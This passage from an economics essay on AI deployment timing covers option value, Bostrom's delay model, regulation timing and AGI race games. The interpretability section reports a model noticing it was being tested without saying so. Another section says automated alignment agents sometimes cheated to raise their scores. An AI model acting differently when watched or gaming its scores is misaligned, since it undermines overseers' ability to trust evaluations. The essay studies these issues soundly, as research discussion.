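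The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale up the technology herself, using only public information. The company may go slower without penalty but may not go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result across everything the company might know or want.

The proof has two steps. First, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by making the decisions herself, because the company may know nothing that she doesn't. Second, the speed limit never does worse than her own decisions would. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, it follows the regulator's own plan. If it goes slower, it must think caution is worth the lost gains, and since it is keener on the technology than society is, society benefits from the caution too.

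They also prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, this is the only such rule the regulator would not later want to replace. That matters because a company may ignore a rule it expects the regulator to abandon.

The guarantee depends on the company being too eager. As the release example showed, a company that receives little of a technology's benefit may be too cautious instead, and a speed cap can't make it go faster. The theorem also doesn't determine how strict the cap should be. A regulator who expects a lot of information to arrive with time will set a lower cap than one who expects to learn mostly from use.

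Koh and Sanguanmoo add that scaling up slowly also gives people time to reduce the harm. This can justify waiting even if nobody learns anything. Suppose that a period of safety training would make half of all dangerous models harmless, without revealing which ones had been dangerous. In the release example, the probability that the model is harmless would rise to 90 percent, and holding back would be worth

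0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 200 = 34,

which is more than the 28 from publishing now.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are less sympathetic to the best-known proposal to wait. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three years without a disaster is some evidence that the systems of those years were safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether a serious danger would have become apparent by then. It is weaker evidence about more powerful systems, which may be dangerous in new ways.

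### How fast is knowledge of AI risk growing?

All these economists had to assume a rate of learning. Nobody has measured that rate for AI, but several studies from 2026 give some idea of it.

One kind of laboratory learning is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one AI system to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards informative descriptions, because omitting something important makes the reconstruction worse. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found cases in which the model registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

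A company can get this information while it waits, and ordinary users would be unlikely to discover it. It also casts doubt on other laboratory results, because if a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety and λ is lower than the testers think.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that had planned to publish a model's weights after such training would have good reason to reconsider, but it could do so only if it had not yet published them.

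Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that had discouraged them and can now understand most of the individual units in even very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis.

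The change at Anthropic may favour a short wait, because useful tools could arrive within a year or so. But a complete understanding, which could settle whether a model is safe, looks further away than the team once hoped. Lindsey also warns that models are becoming harder to monitor, so waiting may teach a company a good deal about a model it has already built and much less about the next one. When a company waits also matters if, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects, safety research goes fastest once the system being studied exists.

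AI could speed up the research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, looked at the score and started again. For all ten problems, the top-scoring methods improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

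Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

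The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Even so, research that would have taken people months may now take days if a test can measure success.

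That condition limits what the study implies for λ. The agents reduced failures that people had already identified and knew how to measure, whereas λ is the chance of discovering a danger that the company doesn't know about. In the release example, better repairs help less than better detection. If the company could always repair a danger it found and then publish safely, holding back would be worth 8 + 52λ, and the λ needed to justify waiting would fall only from 50 percent to about 38 percent. Most of the benefit of waiting comes from not publishing a dangerous model, which requires the company to find the danger.

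*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments from working out what researchers should aim for and how to measure it. Running experiments is the research best suited to today's AI, while the other work depends more on judgement. If AI speeds up only the experiments, waiting a year could produce many more results without improving the questions researchers ask.

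Faster research could also mislead people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to deceive them. Answers to some questions are so hard to check that mistakes go unnoticed. The agents share training data and methods, so they may all make the same mistake, and a hundred studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar practical difficulties at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores.

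The release example shows how overconfidence in research can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company believes that its tests catch 90 percent of dangers when they really catch 30 percent. It waits because it expects holding back to be worth 8 + 36 = 44, but the true value is only 20, less than the value of publishing at once. If the tests then find nothing, the company will believe there is a 98 percent chance that the model is harmless, when the correct figure is 85 percent.

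A company could check its estimate of λ by having one team build models with hidden faults and counting how many of those faults another team finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test of this kind, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had made to misbehave. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it. Such a test would probably overestimate λ, since people can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of. A company whose testers missed half of the planted faults would therefore have little reason to expect a λ above one half for its real model.

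## What if waiting cannot be undone either?

A government that acts too slowly on climate change may leave later generations with greenhouse gases that are hard to remove. But one that acts too fast may spend billions it can't recover on equipment it turns out not to need. In the 1990s economists began to ask whether the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry still holds when both choices are irreversible.

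*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two opposing reasons for restraint. A society that expects to learn more about the damage may want to emit less today, to avoid harm it can't reverse, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid being stuck with useless equipment. In earlier work, Kolstad found that if pollution control involves no sunk costs (those nobody can recover), faster learning means society should emit less now. If some of the costs are sunk, the effect can go either way.

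Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't settle the question. When they added learning to an empirical climate model, the prospect of better information was usually a reason to cut emissions *less* now. The only irreversibility in models like theirs is that emissions can't be negative, and Gollier and colleagues doubted that this limit would ever matter. In other simulations, the build-up of gases mattered more than money sunk in equipment, so climate economics offers no general answer.

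*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) combines both kinds of irreversibility in one model. A pollutant builds up, decays slowly and does damage in proportion to the amount present. The damage per ton changes unpredictably from year to year. At any time, the government can pay a fixed cost to end the emissions permanently. In Pindyck's example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year, ending them costs $2 billion, the pollutant decays at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent.

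Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would act once the damage reaches $16 per ton per year. But if the volatility of the damage is 20 percent, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. At $20, acting immediately would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion.

If the pollution never decayed, the two thresholds would fall to about $11 and $21. Lasting pollution is therefore a reason to act sooner, but uncertainty still roughly doubles the threshold, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting another year adds only one year's emissions. Pindyck warns that this result depends on the policy being irreversible, and that his assumption of complete irreversibility may be extreme.

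The same reasoning can support caution about AI, because it depends on how much of the future each choice fixes. In Pindyck's model, taking the precaution is a larger commitment than doing nothing for a year. But when a company considers publishing a model's weights, publishing is a larger commitment than waiting another year.

### Precautions that do irreversible harm

Cass Sunstein proposed a legal principle based on option value in a 2006 article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic". He argued that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay for an option to prevent it later. He proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, partly because people tend to underrate them and politicians tend to put off paying for distant benefits.

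Sunstein's principle lets regulators decide that flexibility isn't worth what they would give up to keep it. He rejects stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which would forbid an activity until someone proves it safe, because precautions have risks of their own. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a ban on a genetically modified crop may leave people hungry. A rule against every possible irreversible harm would forbid all the available choices, including doing nothing.

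The same conflict arises over AI. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) notes that rival interest groups promote these two principles as guides to regulating AI, and asks whether the principles are compatible.

The release example shows what changes when waiting does permanent damage. So far, a company that held back lost the first-period benefit of 20 but could still obtain the later benefit of 60. Suppose instead that waiting destroys a quarter of the later benefit, perhaps because some of the patients whom the model would have helped die in the meantime. Holding back and learning the truth is now worth 0.8 × 45 = 36, which is still more than the 28 from publishing now. But if the later benefit were 120, holding back would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, and publishing now would be worth

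20 + 0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 200 = 76.

In that case, the company should publish. The bad news principle no longer holds once waiting destroys part of the good outcome, and a more promising technology gives the company a reason to hurry.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this reasoning to human lives. Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day without it. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

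His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live about 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

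which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends on the cure for ageing. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, *x* would have to be below one third.

A society can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*. If the launch takes place after *t* years, life expectancy is

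*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place as soon as the probability of catastrophe falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

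At that point, another year of delay would add just enough safety to make up for the deaths during that year. The table gives the best delays under Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
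| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years and waiting 8.8 years gives 774. Even after that wait, the launch would have a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

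Bostrom then varies the values behind the calculation. Discounting future years favours a later launch, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. People also become more cautious if they value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. In most of these versions, the best delay is still a few years at most.

Safety may not improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their research. He assumes very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the rate before the system was ready, and very slow progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often, in Bostrom's words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which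 means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it.

This plan is risky if the burst never comes. Nobody has yet had such a system to study, so the burst's timing and size are guesses. The pause would also come when the system was most valuable to its owner and perhaps hardest to contain. A developer that hurried to that point and then learned little could not recover the years of research it had skipped.

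### Letting tests set the date

Bostrom's last model replaces a fixed launch date with a rule that depends on test results. In the model, the true risk of a new system is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average is 50 percent. The chance that a system fails a test equals its true risk. Passing one test lowers the average to about 20 percent, and failing one raises it to about 80 percent.

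The formula above shows what one such test could be worth at the start. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best plan is to launch at once after a pass and wait 18 years after a failure. People could then expect to live about 874 years, 100 more than without the test. Bostrom finds smaller gains in his simulations, where tests come only as safety work progresses. As with any information, the test is worth something only if its result can change the launch date.

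### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's calculations cover only the interests of people alive now, and he writes that they do not by themselves support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this part of the analysis first, because policymakers may act on it before anyone completes the rest. He also objects that many people care about future generations, and that most would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life.

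The best delay depends heavily on whose lives count. Suppose the only goal is for humanity to survive and launch superintelligence successfully. Individual deaths then don't count against waiting, because new people are born, and the drawback of delay is the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best delay is about 64 years instead of 8.8. The risk at launch would be about 2 percent.

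People may also hold a view in between. If those alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, then under the same assumptions they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16 percent.

Other critics ask readers to imagine a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call this monstrous, yet Bostrom's first calculation treats it as equal to a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The first launch is arguably better, since the survivors could have children. Bostrom has replied that the calculation was meant only to show when a launch would raise life expectancy, not whether it would be acceptable.

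Even for people alive today, the model overestimates the harm of a short delay. It assumes everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. If the death rate stayed at that lower level and safety improved by 5 percent a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 12 percent, rather than 32 percent. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right threshold is probably between the two. Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom accepts that if a treatment for ageing were on its way without superintelligence, a delay of 50 years might be reasonable.

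Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would stop a few executives from making the choice for everyone. It would not remove the conflict of interest, since an 85-year-old with cancer has far less to lose from an early launch than a healthy teenager.

Delay could also become permanent. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could turn into a ban, or that each new group of decision-makers would find its own reasons to wait. One safeguard would be to agree in advance to end the pause when the risk falls to an acceptable level, instead of on a set date. But someone would still have to measure the risk, and people who wanted to keep waiting could dispute the measurement.

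### What a pause has to cost

Bostrom treats the speed of safety progress as given. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it depend on how a company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed. In the model's worked example, the chance of catastrophe in that time is 75 percent.

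In one of Gan's plans, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples each year in this scenario, so an eighth of it is as much as half was a year earlier. A company that starts a year late can therefore develop its models just as fast with that eighth and use the rest for safety research or customers.

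Gan wants to keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1 percent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, 7.5 months of it at the start would meet both limits, and customers would lose about 4 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no plan can meet both limits, and the company would have to accept more risk or a longer delay.

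These figures are based on judgment, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. They also include lost services but not lost lives. Still, they show that how much is lost in a delay depends on how the company uses the time. If it used all its computing power to serve customers during a pause, the pause would add no safety research, and its existing models could still do harm.

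### The option to regulate

Legislators also have to decide whether to act before they know much. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, Rinehart (2025) argues that they should usually hold off on new AI laws. He answers the common complaint that technology moves faster than the law by arguing that governments hold a real option, since they can legislate now or wait until they understand the problem. Passing a law too early uses up that option. In his view, waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated, because the United States already has consumer protection law, product recalls, court precedents and more than 500 relevant federal rules, standards and other documents.

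A law's effects may also outlast its repeal. Another article from AEI describes early road vehicles that had to travel behind a man with a flag. When the rule ended, people who had seen only slow vehicles did not get out of the way in time, and more of them were hurt. A law that prevents people from using AI may similarly prevent them from learning how to live with it. The story is only an analogy, but it fits Gans's finding that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

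Gibson and Tang (2025), researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School, use the same theory to reach a different conclusion. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats a regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. It recommends erring on the side of caution because the possible harm is so severe, then monitoring the results and revisiting decisions as evidence arrives.

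The two positions differ mainly over what happens after a law passes. If a legislature can easily revise its laws, it gives up little of its freedom to choose later by passing one. Rinehart's argument is strong only if laws are hard to change and legislatures will still be able to regulate later.

Suppose, for example, that a harmful use of AI will prove serious with probability 0.3. Without a law, the serious case would cost society 100 next year. A law would prevent that harm but cost 40 in either case. The legislature will know the truth by next year, but may not have the votes to act on it. If it legislates now, its average loss from being stuck with an unnecessary law is

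0.7 × 40 × (chance that repeal fails) = 28 × (chance that repeal fails).

If it waits, its average loss from being unable to pass a necessary law is

0.3 × (100 − 40) × (chance that passage fails) = 18 × (chance that passage fails).

If repeal and late passage are equally likely to fail, the legislature should wait. If repeal fails 40 percent of the time and late passage 80 percent, the losses are 11.2 and 14.4, so it should legislate now. (This leaves out the law's costs and benefits in the meantime.)

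Most AI laws are too new to give a useful rate of repeal. The early cases suggest that governments can change course quickly, but those cases are weak evidence of how easily a legislature could repeal an AI law after ten years. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Colorado postponed its AI law before it took effect, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the European Union's AI Act. An executive order is much easier to cancel than a statute, and a postponement comes before most companies and officials have adapted to the rules.

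There is also little direct evidence on how hard it becomes to regulate AI once the industry has grown. In other industries, late regulation has been possible but has sometimes taken a very long time. American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s over the objections of public health experts, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. The ban could not undo the lead poisoning that had already happened. Large companies sometimes ask for regulation themselves. Rinehart suggests that Meta supports federal rules on children's apps largely because a single law would reduce its legal risk. An established AI industry might therefore accept a law but heavily influence its contents.

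In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a way to reduce the risks of both acting and waiting. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but give governments better information, more expertise and the legal authority to act later. They warn that if governments start preparing only when the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The proposal would help make Rinehart's option usable, since a government can't use an option to regulate if it has no one who understands the technology. Its weakness is that a government may build this capacity and still not use it in time.

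### Comparing two irreversible losses

When both choices can do permanent harm, calling one of them irreversible isn't enough to decide between them. The legislature's calculation suggests a more useful comparison, in which the decision-maker estimates how likely each choice is to be a mistake, how large the resulting loss would be, and how much of that loss would remain after every realistic attempt to correct it.

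Gibson and Tang discuss breakeven analysis, which helps when nobody can estimate one of these numbers. The analyst works out how large the unknown number would have to be to change the decision, then asks whether that is plausible. If superintelligence were delayed by one year, about 62 million people, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population, would die in the meantime. Even if an immediate launch would have saved all of them, a delay that lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points would, in expectation, save more of the people alive today than it lost. For someone who also counts future generations, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

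This doesn't show that a delay is right, because a year of waiting might achieve less than that. But it shifts the question from which loss is more permanent to how much safer a year's work would make the launch, which researchers can investigate.

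## What if a rival acts while you wait?

In the 1974 models, an owner who leaves a forest standing for a year still has the forest at the end. A company that holds back an AI model can't be sure it will still have the same choice later, because another company may publish an equally capable one first.

Let *p* now be the probability that a rival publishes an equivalent model before the company finishes its tests. Criminals can then use the rival's model, so the tests can't prevent the harm, and society gets the average second-period result of 8. If no rival publishes, holding back is worth 8 + 40λ as before, where λ is the probability that the tests would find a danger if there is one. Overall, holding back is worth

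(1 − *p*)(8 + 40λ) + 8*p* = 8 + 40λ(1 − *p*).

Publishing now is worth 28, so waiting is better only if λ(1 − *p*) is more than one half. For example, if the tests catch 75 percent of dangers, the company should wait only if *p* is below one third. If *p* is above one half, even perfect tests don't justify waiting.

This formula applies if the rival publishes at the end of the first period, too late for anyone to enjoy the first-period benefit of 20. If the rival publishes on the first day instead, society gets 28 whatever the company does. That possibility then doesn't affect the company's choice, and waiting is again better if λ is more than one half. So a rival weakens the case for waiting only if it publishes late enough that society misses some of the early benefits.

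The company may also care about being first. Suppose it receives all the benefits of its own release and none from a rival's, but suffers the full harm from either. With perfect tests, waiting is then worth 48(1 − *p*) − 40*p* to the company, which is less than 28 once *p* is above about 23 percent. Society would want the company to wait at any *p* up to 50 percent.

### Investment races

Economists call this kind of early action preemption. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) describes two firms that can each pay 100 to enter a new market with unpredictable demand. By the paper's formula, a firm with no rival would wait until an index of demand reached about 8.2. When both firms can enter, one enters at 6.3 and the other waits until 12.3. Below 6.3, each firm would rather let the other go first, and above it each would rather lead. At 6.3, leading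 is worth no more than following.

The outcome can be worse if demand is already at 8 when the opportunity appears. Leading is then worth 39 and following 28, but if both firms enter together, entry is worth only 14 to each. Because they can't agree on who should lead, each firm does best to leave its entry partly to chance, and both enter at once 28 percent of the time.

But competition doesn't always make firms act sooner. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) studied two firms that can start research towards the same patent. The patent's value varies unpredictably, and a firm that starts research doesn't know when it will succeed. If success follows almost immediately, the leader starts as soon as the patent is worth the cost of the research, even if a firm without a rival should wait until it is worth twice that.

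If success is likely to take longer, both firms may wait longer than a lone firm would. A firm that starts research gives its rival a reason to start too, because the rival might otherwise lose the patent. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away and the rest sprint. Mutual delay is more likely when the patent's value is very uncertain and when starting first gives only a small advantage. The firms would do better if they planned together, starting one project earlier and keeping the second in reserve.

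Huisman and colleagues give a similar example of two firms that already sell a product and could upgrade it. A firm whose rival could never respond would upgrade when demand reached 12.3, but the two competitors both wait until 24.6, because an earlier upgrade would start a contest that costs them profits they already have. But if each firm expects the other to rush, both rush. And if the reward for being first is large enough, the firms always race, no matter how uncertain the market is.

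AI developers meet one condition for mutual delay because the value of future systems is extremely uncertain. Whether they meet the other depends on how large and lasting the leader's advantage would be, which people in the industry dispute.

When better technology may be coming, the second firm to adopt can have the advantage. In *Strategic investment in technological innovations*, Huisman and Kort (2003) found outcomes ranging from preemption to cases in which the follower does better. A related paper, *Strategic Technology Adoptation Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements*, describes how the outcome depends on the chance that a new technology will arrive soon. When that chance is low, both firms race to adopt the current technology. When it is somewhat higher, they still race to be first, but the follower waits for the new technology. When it is higher still, it is better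 to be the follower, so each firm waits for the other to move. When the new technology is almost certain to arrive soon, both firms wait for it.

A follower can also learn from the leader's experience. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models a market in which the first firm to invest gains a larger market share and the second learns from it whether the project is any good. The firms race if the advantage of going first is greater, and hang back if the advantage of learning is greater. A hospital deciding whether to install an AI system may well have more to gain from waiting, while a developer hoping to build the most powerful system is more likely to benefit from going first.

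### A catastrophe that strikes both sides

A firm that enters a market too early mainly hurts itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers a race between two countries in which the leader's mistake would also ruin its rival. The countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can.

The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and produces a value of *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. If the system isn't safe, the catastrophe costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are

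leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines. When a country subtracts one from the other to decide which role it prefers, that cost cancels. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*q*],

as long as *S* is less than one half. The size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the catastrophe would cost each side 200, and the follower gets nothing from a safe system. If *V* is 50, the leader can expect

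0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10,

and the follower can expect −40. A country that is sure its rival will deploy therefore prefers to deploy first, although it expects to lose by doing so.

Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In Tan's race, holding back gives no protection, because the rival will deploy anyway. The table shows how the example changes as the catastrophe gets worse.

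| Cost of catastrophe to each side | *V* above which leading beats following | *V* at which the leader breaks even | *V* at which both sides together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

Between the second column and the third, countries deploy although even the leader expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". As *D* rises, countries still deploy at the same point, but the value needed to justify deployment increases. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the region and makes more of their deployments harmful.

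A larger catastrophe does hasten deployment if each country thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a country gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. Deploying first then lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would race even if AGI were worth nothing. Both countries can believe their own system is safer. If an accident convinced them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, each would have a stronger reason to hurry. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

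One way to change them is to charge the leader an extra penalty if its system is unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 200 would raise the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 62.5, preventing deployments that the leader expects to leave it worse off. A penalty of 400, twice one side's loss from the catastrophe, would raise the threshold to 112.5, where deployment is worthwhile for both sides together. Nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan suggests that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no one could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. A country that expected to dominate the world might still choose to forfeit the money.

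The other way is to share the prize. If the follower received 44 percent of the value, the countries would again not race until *V* reached 112.5. With an equal split, neither would ever gain by going first. But the winner would have to keep its promise. Huisman and colleagues note that, among ordinary firms, a leader can't credibly commit to paying its rival once it has invested. A country whose AGI gave it power over everyone else would be even harder to hold to a treaty. Tan also argues that sharing too much would be a fairly safe error, because the losses from a late deployment are finite and recoverable. But some of those losses would be permanent, because people would die while waiting for a cure.

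### Does the catastrophe really cancel?

Tan's calculation compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example with *V* at 50, each country would get 0 if both held back, which is better than the leader's −10. A country that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each side expects the other to keep accelerating.

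This is partly justified if the prize is growing. Suppose both countries plan to wait until *V* reaches 62.5, where leading breaks even, and expect a race then. Each would then have an even chance of getting 0 or −40, an average of −20. A country that deployed slightly earlier, at 62, would lose only 0.4. Each therefore has a reason to deploy a little before the other, and trust can break down well before *V* reaches 62.5.

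The result also assumes that the danger is the same whichever side deploys. That may be wrong if a leader with nobody close behind takes more time over safety. Suppose the rival would test for longer if it led without pressure, raising the chance of a safe system from 80 to 90 percent. The follower's expected loss would then be 20 instead of 40, and racing would be worthwhile only if *V* were above 37.5. The size of the catastrophe would matter again, because holding back would make it less likely.

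Tan's game also ends with the first deployment, so a second one adds no danger. This is a reasonable approximation for published weights, since criminals who already have one capable model gain little from another like it. It is less reasonable for systems that might escape control. If two systems each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent, so a country that holds back reduces the risk even if its rival goes ahead.

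The assumption that second place is worth almost nothing is harder to assess. If the follower got 30 percent of the value, the countries in the example would not race until *V* reached about 31, rather than 12.5. So far, developers a few months behind the leaders have still been able to sell useful models. Tan expects AGI to be different because it could improve itself and turn a small lead into permanent dominance. Nobody has seen this happen, but the possibility could be enough to make a government fear coming second.

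### When restraint is stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion about shared catastrophe. In their model, two countries each choose at the start whether to develop AGI carefully or fast. One is certain to get there first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the careful country has a smaller chance, *x*. If either goes fast, both suffer an expected loss of *c* from the added danger.

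Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20 percent. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | Careful | 74 | 54 |
| Careful | Fast | 26 | 6 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, going fast is better whatever the rival does, so both countries go fast and get 50 each, although both could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title. When *c* is 30, a country whose rival is careful does better to be careful too. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

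*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

where the right-hand side, 24 in this example, is what a country gains on average by going fast. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country with a fast rival suffers *c* whatever it does. Restraint therefore requires trust as well as a large enough danger.

The model also shows how much trust. If a country believes that its rival will be careful with probability *k*, being careful is better when

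*kc* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

When *c* is 30, *k* has to be above 80 percent, but 24 percent is enough when *c* is 100. A larger catastrophe thus makes restraint possible between countries that trust each other less. In Tan's model the catastrophe cancels, and the same happens here if *k* is zero, because the left-hand side is then zero however large *c* is. The two models differ mainly in whether a country that holds back has any chance of changing the outcome.

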